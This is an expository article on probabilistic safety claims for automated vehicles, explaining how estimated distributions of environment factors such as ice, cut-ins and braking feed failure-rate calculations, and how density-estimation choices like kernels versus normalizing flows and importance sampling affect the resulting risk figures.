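# Probabilistic safety assurance when the distributions of environment factors are only estimates

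## What a probabilistic safety claim says about the environment

Probabilistic safety assurance is the part of safety engineering that tries to establish how often a system will fail in use and to show that this rate is acceptably low. A typical claim is "in normal operation, this vehicle crashes on fewer than one trip in a million". The claim depends on how the vehicle behaves in each situation and how often its environment produces that situation. Engineers can study the vehicle's behaviour on a test track or in a simulator, but they estimate the frequencies from records of weather, traffic and other people's conduct. Those records are finite, come from particular places and years, and contain few examples of rare events. Most of the work on this problem concerns automated driving and onboard aircraft collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

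A developer normally presents such a claim inside a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety cases are becoming a legal requirement for driverless cars. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft regulation called for a safety case made up of claims, arguments and supporting evidence (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

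The argument has to be about probabilities because nobody can check every case. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) starts from the ideal condition that the system behaves safely for every input that satisfies the stated assumptions, but observes that developers cannot prove this in practice. They can instead require the system to handle safely a large enough share of the inputs it will encounter, with each input weighted by its probability.

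### Conditions, scenarios and frequencies

The stated environment is usually an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which designers intend the system to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, lists rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road category and geographical area among the conditions that the vehicle must recognise, but gives no frequency for any of them. Yet it defines unreasonable risk as an *overall* level of risk, higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable service. Calculating an overall level requires deciding how much weight to give each condition.

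Engineers describe what happens within an ODD as scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. A scenario category describes a kind of situation in words, such as another car cutting in ahead. Scenario parameters are the numbers that turn the category into one concrete scenario. The cut-in test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has two parameters, the distance between the cars and their difference in speed when the other driver starts to move across. The other car then keeps a constant speed and does not react, so those two numbers determine the whole test case.

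Exposure is how often a scenario category occurs, for example the number of cut-ins per hour of driving. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, uses the term for the probability of meeting an operational situation in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. Engineers applying the standard commonly sort situations into broad classes. For example, a simple rule-based procedure in *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for automated hazard analysis, puts city streets and highways in class E4 and parking in class E3 before adjusting for conditions. These classes are enough to rank hazards, but calculating a failure rate requires numerical values for exposure.

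The full set of those numbers is the operational profile, a term from software engineering for the probability distribution over the situations a system meets in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe an ODD as an operational profile without the distribution. Two taxi operators, one in Phoenix and one in Minneapolis, could declare the same ODD covering dry, wet and icy roads, but their operational profiles would be very different. A safety calculation contains an assumed distribution, which is someone's estimate of all or part of the operational profile.

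### The failure probability as an integral and as a sum

Zhao and colleagues write the failure probability per scenario, the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile, as

$$\theta = \int_{D} I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

Here $D$ is the space of all concrete scenarios in the ODD and $x$ is one of them. The indicator $I(x)$ equals 1 if the system fails in scenario $x$ and 0 otherwise. $Op(x)$ is the operational profile, the probability (strictly, the probability density) of meeting $x$. The integral adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios in which the system fails. "Failure" is whatever event the assessor cares about, such as a crash, a near miss or a human driver having to take over.

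Using an indicator of 0 or 1 assumes that the same scenario always ends the same way. Liu and colleagues avoid that assumption by replacing $I(x)$ with a crash probability between 0 and 1. Their $x$ contains the starting positions and speeds of all the vehicles and every action the surrounding drivers take at each step, so the operational profile has to include a model of how people drive.

Developers rarely work with the integral directly. They divide $D$ into $n$ scenario categories that do not overlap, $D_1$ to $D_n$, and the law of total probability gives

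$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i\,Op_i$$

where $Op_i$ is the probability that a random scenario belongs to category $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probability of failure once it does. (With exposures in place of the $Op_i$, the same sum gives failures per hour.) The assumed distribution enters this formula in two places. The weights $Op_i$ are the visible one. But $\theta_i$ is itself an average over the scenarios inside category $i$, and the profile determines how much each of them counts there too. A developer who knows exactly how often cars cut in, but underestimates how closely they do it, will still get the wrong answer.

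Burton concludes that nobody can characterise the input distribution perfectly for something as complex as automated driving, so any failure rate only approximates the one experienced in operation. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how much the system's performance varies between conditions, and the example of a hypothetical vehicle shows how quickly that accuracy can deteriorate.

### Dry roads and ice

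Suppose a vehicle fails once in 10 million trips on dry roads and once in 10,000 trips on ice, and that these are the only two conditions it meets. If 1% of trips are icy, then

$$\theta = 0.99 \times 10^{-7} + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about 1.1 failures per million trips. If 3% of trips are icy,

$$\theta = 0.97 \times 10^{-7} + 0.03 \times 10^{-4} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

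or about 3.1 per million. The risk has nearly tripled, and nobody has touched the vehicle.

Even in the milder case, the 1% of trips on ice account for about 91% of the failures. An error in the dry-road failure rate matters little by comparison. If the true rate were twice as high, the total would rise only from 1.1 to 1.2 failures per million trips. Suppose a regulator allows 2 failures per million trips. The vehicle meets that limit only if less than about 1.9% of trips are on ice, so compliance depends on a proportion that no test of the vehicle can measure.

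### Four reasons the observed rate can differ from the calculated one

Some of the difference comes from variability in the world. A commuter meets ice one January morning and a dry road the next. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, calls this aleatory uncertainty, meaning that the events themselves are random. $\theta$ describes this randomness, and even if $\theta$ were exactly correct, some months would still have more failures than others.

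Sampling error comes from having finite data. If an assessor logs 1,000 trips and finds ice on ten of them, the best estimate of the icy share is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. For the vehicle above, that interval corresponds to an overall rate of about 0.6 to 1.9 failures per million. Estimating the $\theta_i$ from finitely many simulation runs produces the same kind of error.

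That interval is calculated as if the trips were independent, but they are not. Ice comes in cold spells, so the ten icy trips may all have happened in one week, which would make them closer to one observation of ice than ten. Doubt about whether the assumed distribution has the right form, factors and independence assumptions is called model uncertainty. A larger log analysed in the same way would narrow the interval without making the independence assumption more accurate.

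Distribution shift is a difference between the profile when the data were gathered and the profile the system meets later. For example, a hard winter may follow the mild one in which the assessor collected data, or the operator may open a service further north. Popov describes a case in which a change in the mix of conditions worsens the forecast even though no accident has occurred. The model divides driving into five operating conditions. It starts with rough estimates of each condition's accident probability per mile and share of the miles, and updates both as data come in. The most dangerous condition has an initial expected share of 10%. One vehicle then drives 100 miles without an accident, 45 of them in that condition. All five accident estimates improve, but the expected share of the dangerous condition rises to 27.5%. With Popov's illustrative figures, which are far worse than any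 real car's, the mean predicted accident probability therefore rises from about 2.3 to about 3.0 per thousand miles. An analyst who recorded only total miles and total accidents would have reported an improvement.

For a single scenario, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) lists uncertainty about how often the scenario occurs, its parameters and how severe a collision would be, and adds that these uncertainties depend on one another.

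### Counting miles and testing scenarios

The most direct way to learn $\theta$ is to drive and count failures. Mile-based testing has the advantage that nobody has to write down the distribution of scenarios, because ordinary driving draws them from the operational profile, at least the profile of that place and season.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million per trip, a developer needs about 3 million trips in a row without a failure. Estimates of the mileage needed vary with the event and the precision required, from the tens of millions of accident-free miles that Popov cites to the billions that Liu and colleagues give. Waymo had reported 56.7 million miles by January 2025, so large operators can now reach the lower figure. But a developer who wants to know whether a car is safe before it carries passengers cannot wait for a fleet to drive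 that far. The usual statistics also assume a constant failure probability, and Zhao and colleagues point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break that assumption.

So developers turn to scenario-based testing, where they stage the situations they want in simulation or on a track instead of waiting for them to occur. In terms of the sum above, they estimate each $\theta_i$ with tests of category $i$ and then weight the results by $Op_i$. An engineer can run thousands of icy trips in an afternoon, if the simulator models ice accurately enough. But the weights, which real driving supplied automatically, now have to come from an assumed distribution. *CUBICS*, a 2026 paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, lists uncertain or changing operational profiles among the unsolved problems in scenario-level risk assessment.

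Many scenario tests don't weight their results by how often each scenario occurs in operation, because their purpose is to find faults. Software engineers have long distinguished debug testing, which looks for defects to fix, from acceptance testing, which measures how reliable the finished product is. A good debug test targets conditions where failures seem likely and can ignore the operational profile, so its failure count is a poor measure of risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Fixing fifty of those prevents one failure per century, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents twenty.

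Scenario tests are also not always better at finding the faults that matter. Zhao and colleagues analyse a simple case in which one fault sits inside one scenario category and the tester gives every category the same number of tests. With 20 categories, each gets 5% of the tests. If the faulty category makes up 1% of real driving, scenario testing covers it five times as often as road driving and is more likely to catch the fault. If it makes up 20%, road driving covers it four times as often as scenario testing and is more likely to catch the fault. This assumes that both methods are equally good at hitting the fault once they are in the right category, though a clever search algorithm might make scenario testing better at this.

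Liu and colleagues use a separate test for each purpose. Their competency test covers cut-ins and other predefined situations at low, medium and high risk, leaving out trivial cases and those where no car could avoid a crash. A vehicle that passes every case earns a certificate with a stated confidence level. That level depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. They estimate the crash rate with the second test, not the competency test. It simulates continuous traffic, makes dangerous behaviour by other drivers more frequent than in reality, and then corrects the result for the increase.

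The correction matters because easy scenarios also contribute to the risk. A category with a very small $\theta_i$ can still dominate the sum if its $Op_i$ is large enough. Popov objects that current practice assumes, without justification, that testing on difficult scenarios is enough. The objection has some support from a study cited by Liu and colleagues, in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. Scenario tests can support an estimate of risk only if the developer has assigned probabilities to the categories and to the parameters within each one.

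## Choosing the environment factors and estimating their distributions

Before assigning probabilities, a developer has to decide which scenario categories to count, which parameters describe each one, which records to use and what mathematical form to fit to those records. A poor choice in any of these distorts the final risk figure, and the usual error bars do not always reflect the distortion.

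### Which scenario categories to count

UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021 for automated lane-keeping systems, bases its collision-avoidance benchmark on three categories of scenario: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and uncovers an obstacle (a cut-out), or the car ahead brakes. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, have searched for all three in highD, a set of vehicle trajectories taken from drone footage of six places on German motorways. Their software tags each moment with activities such as changing lane or braking and then searches for combinations of tags.

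In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) found 2,992 cut-ins among about 110,000 vehicles. For their experiment, they kept only the 362 in which the other car was clearly slower and less than two seconds ahead. The exposure of cut-ins in the same recordings therefore differs by a factor of about eight between the two definitions. Both counts are valid, and the product of exposure and failure probability can be the same under either definition because the narrower category has a higher failure probability. It would be a mistake to combine the exposure from one definition with the failure probability from tests under the other.

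Splitting a category makes sense when its members behave differently. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the methods behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system for motorway traffic jams, gives the example of another vehicle partly blocking the lane. The framework fits one distribution for cars and another for trucks, and weights them 72% to 28%. But every split leaves fewer records in each part. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in dividing the range of a parameter, where finer steps require more tests and coarser steps leave more of the range unexamined.

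An incomplete list of categories is harder to notice than a badly divided one, because a situation that belongs to no category adds nothing to the calculated risk. One warning sign is a recorded near miss that the software cannot classify.

### Which parameters describe a scenario

A recording of a cut-in contains the positions of two vehicles, sampled many times a second. The developer has to reduce it to a few numbers and make assumptions about whatever those numbers don't describe. One assumption in Regulation 157, for example, is that the car cutting in holds a constant speed.

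De Gelder and Op den Camp tested whether such simplifications change the result of a simulation. They simulated how four models of an attentive driver respond to the recorded movements of the other cars and to a simplified version of those movements. Since highD contains no collisions or near-collisions, they started every scenario at ten different time gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2, which gave 3,620 cut-in simulations for each driver model. They compared the failures using recall, the share of failures with the recorded movements that also happen with the simplified ones, and precision, the share of failures with the simplified movements that also happen with the recorded ones.

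The regulation's parameters did badly in most of the braking comparisons, mainly because the simplified scenarios missed failures. They replace the driver's changing pressure on the brake with an average, which leaves out the hardest braking. In cut-outs, assuming constant speeds and an instantaneous lane change hid nearly all the failures of the two driver models that anticipate trouble earliest. In cut-ins, the errors from the instantaneous lane change were usually failures that did not happen with the real movements, because the simulated driver had less time to react. Adding the other car's acceleration as a parameter improved the match.

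The best set of parameters depended on the driver model and on what counted as a failure. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore recommend that Regulation 157 require a justification of the chosen parameters, and suggest replaying some unsimplified recordings to check that those parameters still work.

An alternative is to derive the parameters from the recordings. In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) began with 53 numbers for each braking scenario: the leading car's acceleration at 50 moments, its initial speed, the initial time gap and the duration. They used singular value decomposition to turn these into new parameters, ordered by how much of the variation between scenarios each explains. The first four explain about 90%. To decide how many to keep, they generated new scenarios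 and measured their distance from recordings they had held back, adding a penalty if the new scenarios were closer to the recordings used for fitting. Four parameters scored best for braking and three for cut-ins.

But a parameter can account for little of the variation and still determine whether there is a crash, as brief, sudden braking might. De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that the 2022 score leaves out the effect on simulation outcomes. In their cut-out tests with the two most anticipatory driver models, three or even five parameters derived in this way seemed too few.

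Weather, light and road surface pose a different problem, because the candidates are numerous and a development fleet rarely encounters the dangerous combinations. BMW's engineers use factor screening, in which experts list the candidates, test drivers vary them on a track, and a regression shows which ones change the system's performance. The BMW paper illustrates this with four factors that might affect how far away a sensor detects a vehicle in the lane: that vehicle's sideways offset, its angle, the speed of the approaching car and rain. Changing one factor at a time over 100 runs indicates that the angle probably does not matter, but testing all 16 combinations in 96 runs shows that it does. The results come from a formula in which the angle has no effect at low speed, and the one-at-a-time design varied the angle only at low speed.

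A factor that barely affects any single sensor may still belong in the model. If it affects several redundant sensors at once, it can make them fail together.

### Why each extra parameter needs more data

Each added parameter makes the distribution harder to estimate. Suppose a developer divides the range of every parameter into ten steps. Two parameters give 100 cells, so 2,900 recorded cut-ins average 29 per cell. Four parameters give 10,000 cells, most of which are empty, and ten parameters give 10 billion cells.

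Methods that smooth between neighbouring cells reduce this problem, known as the curse of dimensionality, but do not remove it. For kernel density estimation, explained below, standard theory implies that halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data with one parameter, 4 times as much with four and 11 times as much with ten. The first cells left without records are those at the edges of the distribution, where most of the danger lies. A developer may therefore reasonably prefer a cruder description of the scenario, one with a distribution that the data can support.

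### Which records to use

Drones capture every vehicle in view, but only at a few sites and for limited periods. *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving* (2022) used drone recordings that contained no accidents, so it could not compare simulated accidents with real ones. Instrumented cars travel further but collect data slowly. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues had 63 hours of driving data from 20 drivers on one prescribed route, with 1,150 braking scenarios and 289 cut-ins. They warn that if the recordings contain no emergency braking or reckless cut-ins, a distribution fitted to them is unlikely to generate any, even with importance sampling (a way of simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur).

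Customers' cars can supply far more data. Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, analysed about 18 million scenarios from Mercedes-Benz cars whose owners had agreed to share data. The cars send a report only when their assistance systems detect a critical situation, so the fitted distribution describes critical situations, not driving in general. The researchers argue that only critical scenarios matter for validation, and that the overall probability of a report could provide the missing scale factor. This argument holds as long as every situation that is dangerous for the new automated system also triggers the older assistance systems. But a perception fault in the new system could make an ordinary situation dangerous, and the older cars would not have reported it.

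Crash records contain the severe cases, but they lack the uneventful trips needed to calculate a frequency and often omit details of the vehicles' motion. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) combines crash records with ordinary driving data, including more than 2 million turns, from which it takes distributions of speed and sideways acceleration.

All these sources are also local. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, note that organisations typically collect scenarios from one region or country and store them in their own formats. Two European projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, are linking these databases so that a developer can search them as one. Pooling helps developers find rare scenarios, but it can give misleading frequencies, because the European average may be wrong for the roads where the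 vehicle will operate.

No suitable records exist for some parameters. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recommends varying these over a plausible range to see how much they affect the result, then concentrating on estimating the influential ones accurately or choosing conservative values for them.

### What a false independence assumption costs

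If the records for two parameters come from different sources, the easiest way to combine them is to treat the parameters as independent and multiply. Suppose a short gap occurs in 1% of cut-ins and a high closing speed also occurs in 1%. Independence gives

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or 1 cut-in in 10,000 with both. Now suppose that impatient drivers tend to do both at once, so that 10% of the short gaps come with a high closing speed. The probability is then

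$$0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.001$$

or 1 in 1,000. If the car crashes only when both conditions occur, the developer has underestimated the risk tenfold, although both of the original percentages were correct.

BMW's framework gives rain and road friction as an example of dependent factors. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also lengthens the braking distance. A model that draws rain and friction independently produces the dangerous combination of late detection and long braking distance too rarely. Assuming independence can also exaggerate the risk, for example if drivers leave more room when they are closing fast.

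With enough joint records, a developer can estimate the combined distribution directly. Otherwise, the framework draws a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and estimates each piece separately:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i\big)$$

A variable's "parents" are the variables with arrows leading to it. BMW's fleet data, for example, record whether a vehicle is a car or a truck but not its mass. The engineers take the distribution of mass for each type from other sources, assuming that mass depends on nothing else in the model once the type is known. The network still contains independence assumptions, but a reviewer can see each one as a missing arrow and question it.

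Small data sets may not reveal whether a dependence matters. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues compared kernel estimates with and without dependence between the derived parameters, using a score where lower is better. With 920 braking scenarios, including the dependence improved the score from 0.99 to 0.84. With 231 cut-ins, assuming independence scored slightly better, at 1.28 against 1.30, and the researchers judged that assumption acceptable for cut-ins. But the score covers all scenarios, most of them harmless, so it can miss errors in the rare dangerous ones. In the example above, 999 cut-ins in 1,000 lie outside the corner where the tenfold error occurs.

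### Parametric fits and copulas

The simplest way to turn records into a distribution is to choose a family of curves, such as the normal or the gamma, and find the member that makes the recorded values most probable. This parametric fit needs little data, since two or three parameters determine the whole curve, and it also gives probabilities for values outside the recorded range.

The probability of extreme values depends on the shape of the chosen distribution family. The cumulative probabilities of a normal and a logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation never differ by more than about 2.3 percentage points. But a value at least five standard deviations above the mean is about 400 times as likely under the logistic distribution (1 in 8,700) as under the normal (1 in 3.5 million). BMW's engineers compare the fitted cumulative curve with the recorded one, which exposes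 a poor fit in the middle of the range but can miss one in the tail. For factors with many records, they also use the single best-fitting curve and disregard the uncertainty in its parameters.

Several parameters together need a joint distribution. A common tool is the copula, which separates the distribution of each parameter from the way they vary together:

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_d) = C\big(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_d(x_d)\big)$$

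Here $F$ is the joint cumulative distribution and $F_j(x_j)$ is the percentile of $x_j$ within its own distribution. The copula $C$ describes how the percentiles depend on each other. BMW's example uses a Gaussian copula, which needs only one correlation for each pair of parameters.

The Gaussian copula's simplicity can make it inaccurate at the extremes. With a correlation of about 0.44, it reproduces the example above, in which 10% of the 1-in-100 gaps come with a 1-in-100 closing speed. If both thresholds are 1 in 1,000 instead, the same copula gives less than 4%. The percentage keeps falling as the thresholds become more extreme, whether or not it does so for real drivers.

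A single Gaussian copula also cannot represent data that fall into several clusters. Reichenbächer and colleagues compared it with a Gaussian mixture, which adds up several bell-shaped clusters, and with a hybrid that combines separately fitted curves for each parameter with a mixture-based copula. On 4.1 million braking scenarios, the Gaussian copula fit far worse than the mixture, giving the typical recorded scenario about one fourteenth of the probability density. The mixture was slightly better than the hybrid on those scenarios, and the hybrid was better on the other 13.6 million, which involved emergency braking. They scored the fits over the whole data set and not separately in the tails, so the comparison does not show which form is best for the rarest cases.

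### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation avoids choosing a family of curves. It places a small bump on every recorded scenario and averages the bumps:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{N h^{d}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of records, $d$ the number of parameters and $x_i$ the $i$-th recorded scenario. $K$ is the shape of the bump, usually a normal curve, and $h$ is the bandwidth, which sets the bump's width. The shape matters much less than the bandwidth. If $h$ is too small, the estimate has a separate spike at each recorded scenario. If it is too large, the bumps blur real features and spread probability into regions where no scenarios occur.

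Suppose the shortest gap on record is 5 metres and the car crashes at gaps below 3 metres. About 2.3% of the bump centred on that record lies in the crash region if the bandwidth is 1 metre, but only about 0.003% if it is half a metre. With the same data, halving the bandwidth therefore cuts that record's contribution to the estimated risk by a factor of about 700.

Analysts often set the bandwidth $h$ by leave-one-out cross-validation. They remove each record in turn and choose the bandwidth that gives the removed records the highest average probability. Most of these records come from the middle of the distribution, so the choice reflects the middle more than the tail. Analysts can recognize a bad choice when small changes in $h$ sharply change the estimated risk.

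### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one. It starts with random points $z$ from a normal distribution and passes them through a series of invertible steps, which together form a function $f$, to produce scenarios $x = f(z)$. Because every step is invertible, the density of any scenario can be calculated by running it backwards:

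$$p_x(x) = p_z\big(f^{-1}(x)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant corrects for stretching. If $f$ doubles every value, the points spread over twice the range and the density halves. Training adjusts the steps to make the density at the recorded scenarios as high as possible. Flows make no assumption about independence and handle many parameters better than kernels do, but they take longer to fit and require more choices, such as the number and type of steps.

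Normalizing flows also have a known weakness in the tails. A random variable $Z$ has a heavy right tail if $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Z}]$ is infinite for every $\lambda > 0$, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, describe a 2020 theorem by Jaini and colleagues, which states that a Lipschitz function (one that can stretch distances only up to some fixed factor) cannot turn a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, into a heavy-tailed one. According to *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025), this limit applies even to widely used and highly flexible designs. Researchers can get round it by starting from a heavy-tailed distribution or by using non-Lipschitz transformations.

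The theorem means that the design of a standard flow restricts which tails it can produce, regardless of the training data. The tail of a cut-in distribution will not necessarily be wrong as a result, because speeds have physical limits and a light tail may be right for them.

### The TNO comparison on highway cut-ins

*Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) reports a TNO experiment that shows how much the choice between kernels and flows can matter. The researchers described each of 2,916 cut-ins from highD with four parameters: the initial speed of the car behind, the forward and sideways speeds of the car cutting in, and the initial distance between the two cars. They fitted both kinds of distribution to these cut-ins, choosing the kernel bandwidth by cross-validation and using a four-layer flow with a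 normal starting distribution.

To see how the amount of data affected the results, they began with 10% of the cut-ins (292) and gradually increased the share, repeating the fit 50 times at each size. They scored each fit by its mean log-likelihood on the cut-ins it had not used, which is the average logarithm of the fitted density at those cut-ins. A higher score means a better fit.

Both methods improved with more data, and the flow fitted better overall. The kernel estimate fitted slightly better only at 10% of the data. Above 30%, the middle half of the flow's 50 scores lay entirely above the middle half of the kernel's.

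The researchers then scored only the extreme cut-ins. A cut-in counted as extreme if no other held-out cut-in exceeded it on all four parameters, or if none fell below it on all four. The kernel estimate did significantly better on these with 40% of the data or less, and the two methods were about equal with more.

For the risk estimate, they simulated a model driver who brakes gently at the first sign of danger and harder as the danger grows. They ran 10,000 simulations with cut-ins drawn from each fitted distribution, and another 10,000 with importance sampling. The collision probability per cut-in came out roughly 40 times higher with the kernel estimate than with the flow, although the driver model, the simulator and the recorded cut-ins were the same.

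The researchers consider two explanations, that kernels put too much probability in the tails and that flows put too little. In their conclusions they lean towards the first. The effect of data size gives this some support. The bandwidth tends to be larger with fewer records, which fattens the tails, and the kernel-based collision probability fell as the data increased. But the flow-based probability fell too. With either method, the calculated risk could fall just because a developer collected more data, even if the traffic and the car stayed the same.

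The researchers could not check either method against the true distribution of cut-ins, because it is unknown, and highD has no near-collisions to count. Scores on held-out data cannot replace such a check, because they measure the fit of the density only where cut-ins were recorded. De Gelder and Op den Camp had noted in 2024 that simulations with the starting distances recorded in highD would produce no collisions. The collisions come from combinations beyond the recorded ones, where two distributions that score equally on the recorded extremes can differ greatly. The researchers could have tested both methods on artificial cut-ins drawn from a known distribution, but the result would have depended on the tail they chose for it.

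The spread between repetitions does not indicate accuracy either. With all the data, the kernel method produces the same distribution every time, so its 50 results were almost identical, while the flow's results still varied with the network's random starting values. Bootstrapping, which refits a distribution to resampled records, would measure the uncertainty within each method but not the factor of 40 between them. An assessor who fits only one distribution cannot notice this difference. Fitting at least two plausible forms and reporting both results takes little time. In this case, the kernel fit took under two seconds and the flow about a minute and a half.

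### From uniform to fitted distributions

A few years ago, many studies did not fit distributions at all. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 papers from 2017 to 2020. Of the 45 that searched for dangerous scenarios by varying parameters that stay fixed during each run, 9 used realistic distributions. The review counted the others as assuming uniform distributions, in which every value in the range is equally likely, including any that did not specify a distribution.

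Most of these studies only searched for dangerous scenarios, which does not require realistic frequencies. In a risk calculation, a uniform distribution can be very inaccurate. For example, a uniform distribution of gaps from 0 to 100 metres implies that 5% of cut-ins have a gap below 5 metres. If the real share is 0.1%, the calculation overestimates the frequency of those cut-ins by a factor of 50.

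Since then, manufacturers have begun to fit distributions to data from their own fleets, as in the BMW and Mercedes-Benz work. The competency test by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, now begins by fitting each scenario's parameters to human driving data. Op den Camp and de Gelder want developers to document and validate their methods for estimating parameter distributions, as they would a simulator.

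Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also question whether one fixed distribution for each category is enough. In *How corner is a corner case?*, they observe that a one-second gap between two cars passing through the same patch of road can be extreme in one traffic situation and ordinary in another. Their model takes about one second of recorded traffic and estimates the distribution of the smallest such gap over the next seven seconds. A generator then produces a scenario at whatever percentile of danger the tester requests. In tests on highD, it came within five percentage points of the requested percentile in 1,422 of 1,440 cases. They measured this accuracy against the estimated distribution, so if the estimate were wrong in the tail, the generator would still score well while producing scenarios more or less extreme than the tester intended.

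*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) argues that behaviour distributions are hard to collect for all types of scenario, and proposes measuring the volume of the parameter space that is dangerous for a vehicle, without using frequencies. It offers a proof that, for highly automated vehicles, comparisons by volume and by probability give approximately the same result. But measuring volume gives every scenario equal weight, as a uniform distribution does. This measure may help a regulator decide which of two vehicles is safer, but it does not provide the crash rate needed for a probabilistic safety claim.

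## Computing the risk and its statistical error

The calculation is short once a developer has a list of scenario categories and a fitted distribution for each. De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) divide it into six steps in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*. The developer identifies the scenarios in the ODD, estimates how often each category occurs per hour, simulates the vehicle's response, and calculates the expected harmful events, the expected injuries and the risk, in that order. They wanted a numerical result because ISO 26262 has only five levels of risk, and the level a hazard receives depends heavily on which engineers rate it.

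The simulation step needs the most care. The failure probability of a real controller is an integral that nobody can solve by hand, so engineers estimate it from a finite number of simulated scenarios. This adds sampling error to the error already in the assumed distribution.

### Monte Carlo estimation

Monte Carlo estimation draws $n$ scenarios at random from the assumed distribution, simulates each one and takes the share that end in failure:

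$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(x_k), \qquad x_k \sim \hat p$$

Here $\hat p$ is the fitted density of the scenario parameters, as opposed to the true density $p$, and $I$ is the same failure indicator as before. The standard error is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. It does not depend on the number of parameters, so the method works for descriptions far too detailed for a grid of cells. But the method is slow for rare events. To estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10%, an engineer needs about 100 million runs, enough to produce about 100 failures.

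BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives an example with illustrative numbers. From 100,000 simulated encounters with a partly blocked lane, it estimates the probability of an injury above a certain severity as 5.6 ± 1.1 in 100,000 (95% interval). Multiplying by 0.02 encounters per hour gives 1.1 ± 0.2 such injuries per million hours. The framework states that this interval covers the risk as the model defines it. The multiplication treats the encounter rate as exact. If the true rate were 0.03 per hour, there would be about 1.7 such injuries per million hours, well outside the interval.

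### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for having done so. The engineer chooses a sampling density $q$ that favours dangerous scenarios, draws from it instead of from $\hat p$, and multiplies each result by the ratio of the two densities:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(x_k)\,\frac{\hat p(x_k)}{q(x_k)}, \qquad x_k \sim q$$

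A scenario that the engineer has made 50 times as common counts for one fiftieth as much.

The icy-road vehicle from earlier shows how this works. It fails once in 10,000 trips on ice, and the developer assumes that 1% of trips are icy. Among a million ordinary Monte Carlo trips, 10,000 are icy and produce one failure on average, which is too few for a useful estimate. Suppose the developer makes half of the simulated trips icy instead. The 500,000 icy trips now produce about 50 failures, each with a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$. The contribution of ice to the risk is therefore

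$$\frac{50 \times 0.02}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

This is the same answer that ordinary sampling would give on average, but its relative error is about 14% instead of 100%.

Now suppose that 3% of real trips are icy. The correct weight is 0.06 and the correct contribution is $3 \times 10^{-6}$. The simulated trips and the 50 failures are exactly the same as before, so nothing in the simulation would alert the developer to the mistake. A hundred million runs would only give the wrong answer more precisely. In general, as $n$ grows, the remaining error approaches

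$$\int I(x)\,\big(\hat p(x) - p(x)\big)\,dx$$

Neither $n$ nor $q$ appears in this expression. Better sampling can remove the simulation error, but the weights contain the assumed distribution, so any error in that distribution carries over to the result.

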